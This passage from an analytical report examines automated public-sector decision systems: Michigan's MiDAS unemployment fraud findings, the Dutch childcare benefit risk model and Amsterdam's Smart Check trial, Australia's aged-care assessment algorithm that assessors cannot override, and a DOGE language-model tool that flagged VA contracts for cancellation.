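The state dropped criminal charges against 186 people in July 2017, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) reports that by February 2019 the state had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people and was still looking for about 500 others. The average refund was about $520, much less than the bills, partly because the agency had never collected many of the penalties.

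In February 2017, the agency settled the federal case by agreeing to send fraud findings by mail as well as email, obtain weekly wage figures and delay collection during appeals. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% and prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified. But Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency was still garnishing the wages of some claimants who had missed the 30-day deadline.

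Refunds did not compensate anyone for a lost home or a bankruptcy. In September 2015, Grant Bauserman filed a state lawsuit seeking damages for the claimants. The agency had told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency seized his tax refund before conceding that he had been entitled to every payment.

The state argued that the claimants had sued too late and that it could not owe them damages. An appeals court dismissed the case as too late in 2017. The Michigan Supreme Court revived it in 2019, holding that the six-month deadline ran from the seizure of a person's money, not from the original finding. In July 2022 the same court ruled 4–3 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights and no other adequate remedy exists.

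The parties settled for $20 million, and a court approved the agreement in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions. Carr reports that about 3,000 people share the money, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

Plaintiffs in a separate federal suit tried to represent all 67,740 people whose fraud cases had involved MiDAS. In December 2020, the District Court refused to let the suit proceed as a class action because people had been harmed in different ways. Some had never received a notice, some had received a confusing one, and only some had their wages averaged. Each claimant in Michigan had to show which of these faults had caused the harm, whereas Robodebt's debts had shared a single fault.

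### The replacement

MiDAS itself remained in use for 11 more years. In April 2023, the agency signed a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte to replace it (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signed*, 2023). Employers began using the new system, MiUI, in February 2026. To transfer claimants' records, the agency closed its website, phone lines and offices for a week in November (Briscoe, *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*, 2026). Turning off the fraud decisions had been easy by comparison, so by the definition used here, Michigan depended on MiDAS to handle claims but not to accuse people of fraud.

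MiUI opened to claimants on 9 November 2026. It automates routine work so that staff can spend more time on complicated claims, Briscoe reported in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (2026). There is some reason for caution about the contractor, Deloitte, because *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes wrongful denials by the company's public health insurance system in the state. MiUI has been in full operation for less than a month, which is too short a time for appeals to show how often it gets a claim wrong.

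## Dutch welfare risk scores: the childcare benefits scandal and Amsterdam's later trial

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a "risk classification model" that learned from past cases which benefit applications were likely to contain a mistake. In Australia and Michigan, by contrast, officials wrote the rules that produced the false debts. The Dutch model later became the best-known part of a scandal in which the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

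The benefit helps cover childcare costs for parents who work or study. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a study of the model, explains that the state reimburses a third of the costs for high-income families and up to 96% for low-income families. The state pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so a mistake in an application can cause months of overpayments that then become a debt.

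### How the model scored an application

Each month, before the benefits office made any payments, the model scored every pending application from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the junior finance minister's letter describing the model to parliament. Caseworkers reviewed as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for that month. A separate version of the model scored applications for housing benefit.

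The office trained the model on applications that staff had already checked by hand. If, for instance, these contained more mistakes among families who lived over 10 kilometers from their daycare, a longer distance raised the score. The model also used income, existing benefit debts, the type of care, and the applicant's age, partner and number of children. Parents who paid only a small part of the daycare bill often got a considerably higher score, because staff had found more mistakes in such cases. A manager from the consulting firm Deloitte helped develop the model further until 2016, according to the record of a hearing in the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2023).

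Another feature was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The office included it partly because a criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and claim benefits, and partly because staff had found more mistakes in foreigners' applications. Not having Dutch citizenship raised an applicant's score. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch.

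A foreign passport alone could not put anyone among the highest scores, but people who had one often had other features that raised their scores. The selected group disproportionately included foreigners, single people and people with low incomes. Only 23% of the childcare applicants in this group had a partner, compared with 86% of all recipients, according to the official *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. The model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which indicates how long they have lived in the Netherlands. The government did not draw attention to this second link with nationality until the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022).

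The childcare model gradually gave citizenship less weight as it received more examples of correct applications from foreigners, and the office removed citizenship from the model in October 2018. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that the odds of selection for people of foreign descent were 8.4 times those of other recipients in 2014 and still 5.7 times in 2018.

### What the caseworker knew

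Caseworkers who opened a selected file knew neither its score nor the reason for it. This may have reduced automation bias, since they had no number to defer to, but it also kept them from noticing when a high score rested on, say, an outdated address.

The caseworker checked the application against the law and, if something seemed wrong, asked the parent for documents. New applicants received nothing in the meantime, sometimes for several months. Parents who had asked for an increase kept receiving the old amount.

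The government's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* covers 26,054 cases from 2014 to 2019, involving 20,022 people, in which a risk classification model selected childcare benefits for manual review. Caseworkers stopped the benefit in 39% of cases, lowered it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%. On average they cut it by €4,488, or 45%.

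Many of the parents in the 63% of cases where the model appeared to be right had simply not replied. The office asked for documents in 18,306 cases and received none in 7,946. The law required the office to send a reminder before stopping a payment, but in 6,699 cases it stopped the benefit without sending one. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledges that the office lost or failed to record some documents that parents had sent. As in Michigan, a missing reply or form could count against someone who had done nothing wrong.

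### The feedback loop

The model's scores determined which applications caseworkers checked, and the office regularly updated the model with their findings. Because of this feedback loop, if caseworkers wrongly marked an application as incorrect, the model could learn to give similar applications higher risk scores.

Suppose that 10 in every 100 applications contain a real mistake, among couples and single parents alike. Of the people whose applications are correct, 10% of the couples and 40% of the single parents miss the office's letter. If caseworkers treat every unanswered letter as a fault, then for every 100 applications they check, they record:

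*couples: 10 + 0.10 × 90 = 19 faults*

*single parents: 10 + 0.40 × 90 = 46 faults*

The updated model would rate single parents as more than twice as risky as couples, although they had made no more mistakes. More single parents would then receive letters, and more would miss the letters.

Checking some applications at random, a common remedy, would not solve the problem in this example, because caseworkers would also treat a randomly chosen parent's failure to reply as a fault. Random checks do reveal mistakes among people the model would never have selected, and the Dutch office did add random cases to its training data.

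Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) calls the system a "discriminatory loop", but the declining weight of citizenship suggests that new findings could also correct the model. It is unclear which effect was stronger.

### How a small fault became a large debt

Until the end of 2019, the office applied the law so strictly that a minor fault could cost a family all the benefit it had received. According to Amnesty International, such faults included a missing signature on the daycare contract and a late or incomplete payment of the parents' share of the bill.

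Suppose two families each have a daycare bill of €15,000 for the year, and each pays €100 too little of its own share. The poorer family has received 96% of the bill from the state and the richer one a third. If the office reclaims everything, then:

*poorer family's debt = 0.96 × €15,000 = €14,400*

*richer family's debt = €15,000 ÷ 3 = €5,000*

The same €100 shortfall costs the poorer family almost three times as much, and it has less money to repay the debt.

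If the office had labeled a parent a fraudster and was reclaiming more than €3,000, it automatically assumed intent or gross negligence without checking. Parents with this second label could not repay in installments. The office used the threshold to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. It applied the second label after 3,085 of the childcare selections, about 12%.

The office had introduced the model partly to catch mistakes before overpayments grew into large debts. But under the strict rule, finding a small mistake could itself create a large debt.

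### How much of the harm came from the model?

The model probably never selected most of the victims. By the end of 2025 the government had paid just over €1.7 billion in basic compensation, an average of about €40,400 per parent, which implies about 42,000 recognized victims. The data analysis found that the model had selected childcare applications from 4,451 recognized victims, roughly a tenth of that total. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the analysis, published in January 2024, leaves out 2013 and the victims the government recognized later.

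The people whom the model selected also fared no worse than those whom the office chose in other ways. In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits office compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks. The childcare comparison group came from a simpler method that selected people with large benefits. Excluding a subgroup made up only of recognized victims, 146 of 500 parents in the model's group had become recognized victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the comparison group.

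Among parents who had not fully replied, caseworkers sent reminders to 71 of the 221 whose childcare cases the model had selected, compared with 14 of the 197 in the other group. But they also marked the model's selections more often for a manual check of every future change. Two outside professors reviewed the study's method, but the office's own staff read the files and did not reassess whether any decision had been correct. The study therefore suggests that caseworkers treated the model's selections much like other cases, though they may have treated both groups equally badly.

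Officials also searched for organized fraud manually. When they suspected between 120 and 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, Amnesty reports. In 2014, the odds that the office's special anti-fraud operation, CAF, would target someone of foreign descent were 16 times those for other recipients, according to Equinet. That is about twice the ratio for the model. Even the simpler method based on large benefits had a ratio of 5.6, presumably in part because poorer families receive larger benefits. None of these ratios separates the effect of nationality from that of income or family situation.

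The Dutch data protection authority's report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020), found that the citizenship feature in the model and the use of nationality in the manual hunts were discriminatory. It also found that the office had unlawfully processed the second nationalities of Dutch citizens. In July 2017 the tax authority had told the regulator that it held no such data and did not use nationality to choose whom to check. Almost two years later, the head of the benefits office admitted that these answers had been incorrect or incomplete.

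The model and the fraud investigations overlapped somewhat, because the office passed some risk scores to its investigators. It had told parliament that it did not use the model in CAF investigations, but corrected that statement in 2022. The accounting firm PwC later found that sharing the scores had not directly led the office to cut or stop benefits.

Parliament held two inquiries. The first, in 2020, called the injustice unprecedented. According to Amnesty's account of its findings, for years parents had no chance of proving their innocence, and the office had to recover enough money to cover its fraud detection costs. This gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were true. The second inquiry, which the Tweede Kamer published in 2024 as *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), examined the model in more detail. It criticized the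 lack of statistically relevant risk indicators and the failure to correct for bias. It concluded that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma, and noted that the office had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

Most of the financial damage seems to have come from the recovery rule, while the model and the manual hunts influenced who suffered it. Under the same rule, the office would still have ruined families over missing signatures even if the model had been unbiased, though not always the same families. If the rule had reclaimed only what a parent had no right to, far fewer foreigners and single parents would have faced debts of thousands of euros, but the office, using the biased model, would still have discriminated against them by delaying their payments and demanding more paperwork.

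### Switching the model off

A deputy ombudsman had questioned the citizenship feature as early as 2013. After the office explained it, he concluded that the rules were not discriminatory by design but could be in practice. The office later evaluated the model's technical performance and the money it brought in, but the ministry admitted that the office paid too little attention to the model's purpose and overall results.

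The office stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the caseworkers to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints. It abandoned the model for good in July 2020 because the model did not comply with European privacy law. The office did not depend on the model in the sense used here, because it already had other ways to choose cases and could pay benefits without risk scores.

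The effects were harder to undo than Robodebt's because there was no single wrong calculation to reverse. The Dutch model combined dozens of features whose weights changed over time, and the office says it cannot reconstruct the model's selections. Nobody can now establish which parents would not have been selected had they been Dutch. In December 2024 the government was still considering whether to compensate people for the use of the model itself.

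### Compensation in 2026

About 69,500 parents had applied for compensation by the deadline at the end of 2023. Two years later, the recovery agency had assessed nearly all of them, apart from some who were hard to reach. Recognized victims receive at least €30,000, and about 60% received exactly that. The recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, roughly four times the total basic compensation, because it also pays for further damages, practical support and administration.

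The government hopes to finish the recovery operation in 2027, but many parents still have claims for further damages. Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, a foundation that helps parents settle these claims, reported in 2026 that its method costs more than planned, partly because the ministry asks for so many supporting documents. In July 2026 a district court imposed penalty payments in the recovery operation.

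The state still pays these benefits in advance, as the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025) confirms. Advance payment was one cause of the debts, and more than six million households rely on the benefits. The benefits office has been testing a new selection model for housing benefit. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

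### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

In 2019 Amsterdam began to develop Smart Check, a model meant to avoid the mistakes of earlier systems. It was meant to take over from caseworkers the decision whether to send each new welfare application to an investigator. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and in more than half of their cases they found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of the mistakes in applications and save €2.4 million a year.

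Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their main account appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city gave them several versions of the model and ran tests for them on data it could not legally share.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out nationality, gender, age and postal code. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how each feature affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 would go to an investigator.

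The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, did not. The council's criticism led the city to drop several features, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

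### Four ways to measure bias

The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model turned out to be biased against foreigners even though nationality was not among its features. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original version:

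| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against foreigners, but the last suggests the opposite, since a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The figures are consistent because the two groups differed in how many applications the data marked as worth investigating: about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. The measures are linked by a formula:

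*share of blameless applicants flagged = p ÷ (1 − p) × w ÷ (1 − w) × h*

Here *p* is the share of applications worth investigating, *w* the share of flags that are wrong and *h* the share of problem applications that the model catches. If *p* differs between two groups but *w* and *h* are the same, the model must flag a larger share of the blameless people in the group with the higher *p*. No adjustment can make all the measures equal for both groups unless the model makes no mistakes. If past investigators were more suspicious of foreigners, the difference in *p* may result partly from bias.

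The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On this measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few governments do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

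To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the others. Among blameless applications, they did the reverse. This removed most of the gap. But the new version treated parents and people without children more unequally than the old one had, and the city had not compared these two groups.

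### The pilot, and the decision to stop

In the summer of 2023 the city used the corrected model on real applications, nearly 1,600 in all. It flagged more people than caseworkers would have done, and its flags were about as likely to be justified as theirs. The bias had also returned in reverse. Women were 22% more likely than men to receive a false flag, and Dutch applicants were now worse off than foreigners. (The journalists' accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications alongside the model or whether it had fully replaced them.)

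The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for the population it was scoring. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city could have raised the threshold, but Lighthouse Reports found no equally simple explanation for the reversed bias.

The project's manager wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. But the team could not rule out that it discriminated, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. It had cost an estimated €535,000. The Algorithm Register's entry for *Researchworthiness* lists September 2023 as the end date, so the model was apparently already out of use when he announced his decision.

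Amsterdam had taken most of the precautions that the tax authority had neglected, and its model was still no better than the caseworkers. The pilot limited the damage because the city checked the results against goals it had set beforehand and an official was willing to end the trial. If Smart Check had stayed in use for 79 months, as the tax authority's model did, it would have scored about 42,000 applications at the pilot's pace. The city could also stop more easily because it still had people who could do the screening. The two cases are not fully comparable, since a false flag in Amsterdam led to an investigation and did not by itself create a debt for a whole year's benefit.

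The city returned to screening by caseworkers, although its own tests had found bias in their decisions. It promised a report on that bias, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

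## Australia's aged-care assessment tool: staff who may not overrule the algorithm

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set the level of government-funded help that older Australians receive at home. The trained assessors who interview them cannot change the result, even when they are sure it is wrong. Amsterdam moved in the opposite direction when it gave up its fraud model and caseworkers went back to deciding whom to investigate.

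The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing uses for the Support at Home program. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, expects about half a million assessments a year, according to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026).

### From an interview to a level of care

An assessor asks an older person about their health, mobility and circumstances and enters the answers in the tool, which can take three hours in a complex case. Officials told a Senate hearing that about 24% of assessments take place by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. If necessary, the assessor also uses some of the tool's 11 clinically validated tests for things such as mobility, memory and depression. One algorithm then assigns a funding class, and another assigns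 a priority category that affects how long the person waits for care.

Internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describe three layers in the funding algorithm. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well existing help meets their needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make a case more complicated than others with similar abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers, while the third consists of regression equations. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the algorithm rules-based, but the weights in these equations come from data on past cases, as they do in a learned risk score.

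A second official, the assessment delegate, makes the formal decision. The delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly but cannot change the class. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for, since "they can't change it, but they're the decision maker". An official replied that they were "a point of check and balance".

Assessors can also write notes in free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. Suppose a man can still wash and dress on the day of the visit but is losing strength every week. If the tool has no question about the speed of his decline, the assessor can describe it only in the notes. The notes help her write his support plan after the algorithm has set his funding.

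### How assessors lost the power to override

The department began developing the tool in 2020. In a small 2022 trial, assessors practiced on actors playing older people and could override the algorithm. Officials told the Senate hearing that the government decided to remove this power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance from the department had promised assessors an override.

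The department explained the new limits to assessment organizations on 31 October 2025, the day before they took effect. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend a move to a nursing home or short-term help such as end-of-life care. But they had to accept its result for ongoing help at home, because the Rules fix the criteria for each class. The department also planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the organizations, which carry out assessments under contract.

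Officials had prepared an answer in case anyone objected that they were "removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". They would say that the algorithm was based on data from more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors still used their judgment when filling in the tool, and that the department would monitor the results.

The government's main reason was consistency. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the hearing that people with similar needs had received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, 20–25% of the home care packages that assessors approved were at level four, the highest, but the share was as high as 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh said that some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds. Because the aged-care budget is limited, generous decisions in one place can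 also lengthen waits elsewhere.

These are real problems, and an unrestricted override could bring them back. But a consistent algorithm can still make systematic errors, such as putting everyone with a certain set of answers one level too low. The department could have kept the override and monitored its use. If assessors raised 40% of results in one region and 5% in another, the department could have used the reasons the tool already requires for each override to check whether the assessors were too lenient or the algorithm was failing to account for something. Without the override, it has lost much of this information. Officials at the hearing could not say how often delegates had challenged a result.

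### What the requests for review show

People who disagree with a decision have 28 days to ask the department to review it. According to Liao, the department received 989 requests in about seven months, roughly ten times the monthly rate under the old system, when it received 170 in all of 2024–25. By early June 2026 it had finalized 606 of the 989.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
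| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| Request invalid | 102 |
| Unexplained | 65 |

The department changed the decision in 22% of all finalized requests, but in 59% of the 224 where it either affirmed or changed the decision. An earlier count, given at the Senate hearing, was 24 changes in 181 finalized requests, or 13%.

These percentages don't measure the algorithm's error rate. At half a million assessments a year, only about one in 300 led to a request for review, and the people who asked were not a random sample. People who get too much help have no reason to complain, and some who get too little may be too ill to ask or may not know that they qualify for more.

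A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *e* be the share of all decisions that are wrong, and let *k* be how many times likelier people with a wrong decision are to obtain a ruling than people with a right one. If the department changes every wrong decision it reviews and affirms every right one, then:

*e ÷ (1 − e) = (132 ÷ 92) ÷ k*

If people with wrong decisions and people with correct ones are equally likely to obtain a ruling, 59% of all decisions are wrong. If people with wrong decisions are 10 times likelier to obtain one, the error rate is 13%, and at 100 times it is 1.4%. Nobody has measured this ratio, *k*, so the reviews don't establish whether the tool gets most decisions wrong or very few.

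Even the assumption about the reviewers is doubtful, because they probably have to apply the same Rules. If so, they can correct a wrong answer in the assessment but not a badly chosen weight in the algorithm, and a decision that resulted from a bad weight would appear in the table as affirmed. But some of the changes may have nothing to do with the algorithm, because people can also contest other decisions by the assessment organizations.

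### Other signs of trouble

The clearest sign of a systematic error comes from patients with motor neurone disease, which causes increasing paralysis and can progress very quickly. Liao writes that the tool's results repeatedly failed to reflect how urgently these patients needed help. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for them, but the algorithm might still miss an equally fast decline from another illness.

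Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* suggests that errors may have a technical cause, because the error rates of the 11 tests compound when assessors use them together. If each test were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people (0.95^11). The real effect is probably smaller, since assessors rarely need every test and a slightly wrong score may not change the funding class.

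The long waits for care are weaker evidence against the algorithm, because waits were already long before assessors lost the override. The audit office found that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025 and that the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. A year later Rae said the median wait was under a month, which suggests an improvement, although a few very long waits usually pull an average above the median. But a wrong priority category can still put people too far back in the queue for care after they are assessed.

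The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits, rising prices and out-of-pocket fees among the problems that may be undermining the program. It would therefore be hard to tell from hospital admissions alone how much harm the algorithm has done.

### What the Ombudsman did and did not examine

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose 2017 report had helped ministers defend Robodebt, began investigating in April 2026, after hundreds of people had complained. The patients' group MND Australia, in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), warned that an inquiry into the complaints might never examine the algorithm itself.

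The Ombudsman's report of 26 October was much more critical than the one on Robodebt. The October report concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had introduced the tool without a meaningful risk assessment, and its public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests.

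But the investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. MND Australia's warning had been partly right. The finding of unreasonable administration concerns structural risk and does not establish how large the technical fault is.

The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it had used to improve the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

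The department's own papers support this answer. In one of them, the consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed the 2023 trial data to judge whether they were suitable for building a funding model. The review did not cover whether such a model would work well enough to "remove the role of a human decision-maker". Taylor Fry also thought it prudent to run a new funding system for a time before letting it affect anyone's money. Fewer than 3% of the participants had completed the tests for incontinence or depression, probably because few people needed them, so the trial provided at most about 660 cases for each test. The later assessments may have filled the gap, but even a large number of assessments can include too few examples of some conditions.

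### Two Robodebt recommendations, three years later

The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. Recommendation 17.1 called for a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. Recommendation 17.2 called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, though the department probably could not have created one alone.

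The department knew about the first of these before it launched the tool. In an email of 19 October 2025, an official wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", but also noted that the Rules did not contain the regression equations. A year later the Ombudsman said the tool was a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. Both descriptions can be true, because the department could read the equations but the public could not. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, 11 months after the launch. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

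Neither recommendation is law yet. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records a public consultation that ended in January 2025. On 20 July 2026 the government listed a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies among its AI priorities, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that in September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would make both recommendations law. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards, according to an article on Chaney's website, *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). A spokesperson for the Attorney-General said consultations were continuing.

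### A narrow way around the algorithm

In July, Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the Senate had already passed a bill by the opposition's Anne Ruston to restore the override, with the governing Labor Party voting against it. The bill has not become law, and Rae has chosen a narrower solution.

From 11 January 2027, an assessor may advise the department that the tool is unsuitable for a person with complex conditions. If an official there agrees, the department can use what Rae calls "an alternate clinically informed approach". This is narrower than an override, which would let the people handling the case correct any result they believed was wrong. The assessor must instead persuade the official that the tool does not suit the person, so the new route may not help when the tool gets an ordinary case wrong.

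The department would also need enough staff to handle these requests. If assessors used the route for 1% of half a million assessments a year, the department would receive about 420 requests a month. It finalized fewer than 90 reviews a month in the tool's first seven months.

The government accepted six of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations but did not adopt the override. Rae argues that there has "always been human oversight" because a person carries out every assessment. That person can make sure the answers are accurate, but cannot overrule the tool if accurate answers lead to the wrong level of care.

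In November 2026 a Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law to let assessors override the tool. Its interim report found that flawed scoring delays care and forces people into nursing homes or hospitals too early, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). Yesil gives no figures for these harms and points out that an override would not repair the algorithm. But it would let assessors correct cases during the repair.

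Australia could restore assessors' power to override the algorithm fairly easily, because trained people still interview everyone. It could also undo some past mistakes. If the department found a wrong weight in the algorithm, it could rerun the stored answers and identify everyone whose class would change. This would be harder with a language model, since a second run might change some results for reasons unrelated to the correction. Rerunning either system would not recover facts that the assessor never recorded.

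Nobody yet knows how large the fault is. By the start of December 2026, the tool had been in use without an override for 13 months, which at the expected pace means about 540,000 assessments. An error rate of even 1% would mean about 5,400 wrong decisions.

The government has announced an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, due in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could measure the error rate by having experienced clinicians reassess 1,000 randomly chosen people without seeing the algorithm's results. If the clinicians found 100 results to be wrong, the error rate among everyone assessed would probably be between 8% and 12%. Because clinicians disagree with one another, which is why the government wanted an algorithm, at least two would need to assess each person independently.

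## Public contracts: a language model that chose what to cancel

In March 2025 a language model marked more than 2,000 contracts of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for possible cancellation. VA officials could ignore the list, unlike Australia's aged-care assessors, who cannot overrule their algorithm. The harm the list could do therefore depended on how carefully officials checked it.

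The VA runs 170 hospitals and provides health care for more than nine million veterans, with the help of many private suppliers. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, wrote the tool for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the flagged contracts and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, all of whom called the code flawed.

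### What the tool asked the model to do

The tool first asked an OpenAI model to extract basic facts from a contract, such as the supplier, the services and the total value. It then asked whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. Both times the model received only the contract's first 10,000 characters, a few pages that contain little more than a summary. OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA already had a contract for.

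Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis, quotes the prompt. The prompt instructed the model to spare direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, and "necessary consultants that can't be insourced". Anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" was munchable, as was any service that VA employees could easily provide. The prompt did not explain how to count layers or what made a consultant necessary. It also did not specify which contracts federal law required or what work the VA had the staff to take over.

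The model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices because internet access was several layers away from a patient. It also flagged a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. It had entered "not found" for every basic fact about that contract, then labeled it munchable because there was no evidence of direct clinical support. The criteria allowed the answer "N/A" for amendments to contracts, but not for contracts on which the model had found no information.

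Some instructions conflicted. The prompt protected the "maintenance of critical medical equipment" but listed "healthcare technology management", the usual name for looking after such equipment in hospitals, as munchable. The prompt also exempted a long list of audits and compliance reviews, but the model still flagged many of them as "soft services".

ProPublica found that a section headed as clarifications of past errors dealt only with contracts the model should have flagged but didn't. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. If reviewers report only the contracts a tool misses, each revision will flag more, and nobody will learn how many it flagged by mistake.

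### Contracts worth $34 million each

The model output a value of $34 million for each of about 1,100 contracts, some of which were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases it had used an irrelevant number from the page, and in others it had received an outdated version of the contract. The correct values were available in a public database.

Simple arithmetic would have exposed the error. Together, those 1,100 contracts would have been worth $37.4 billion, or $34 million each. According to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025), all of its nearly 90,000 contracts were worth a little over $67 billion, or about $750,000 each on average. Sorting the list by value would also have exposed the error, because the same figure would have appeared more than a thousand times.

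Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the values. The mistake may not have changed which contracts the model flagged, since the criteria hardly mentioned cost, but it could have misled officials about how much a cancellation would save. DOGE also published incorrect savings figures without any known use of a model. Defense News (2026) reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that DOGE had claimed $1.76 billion in savings from ending a military health IT contract that had not been ended.

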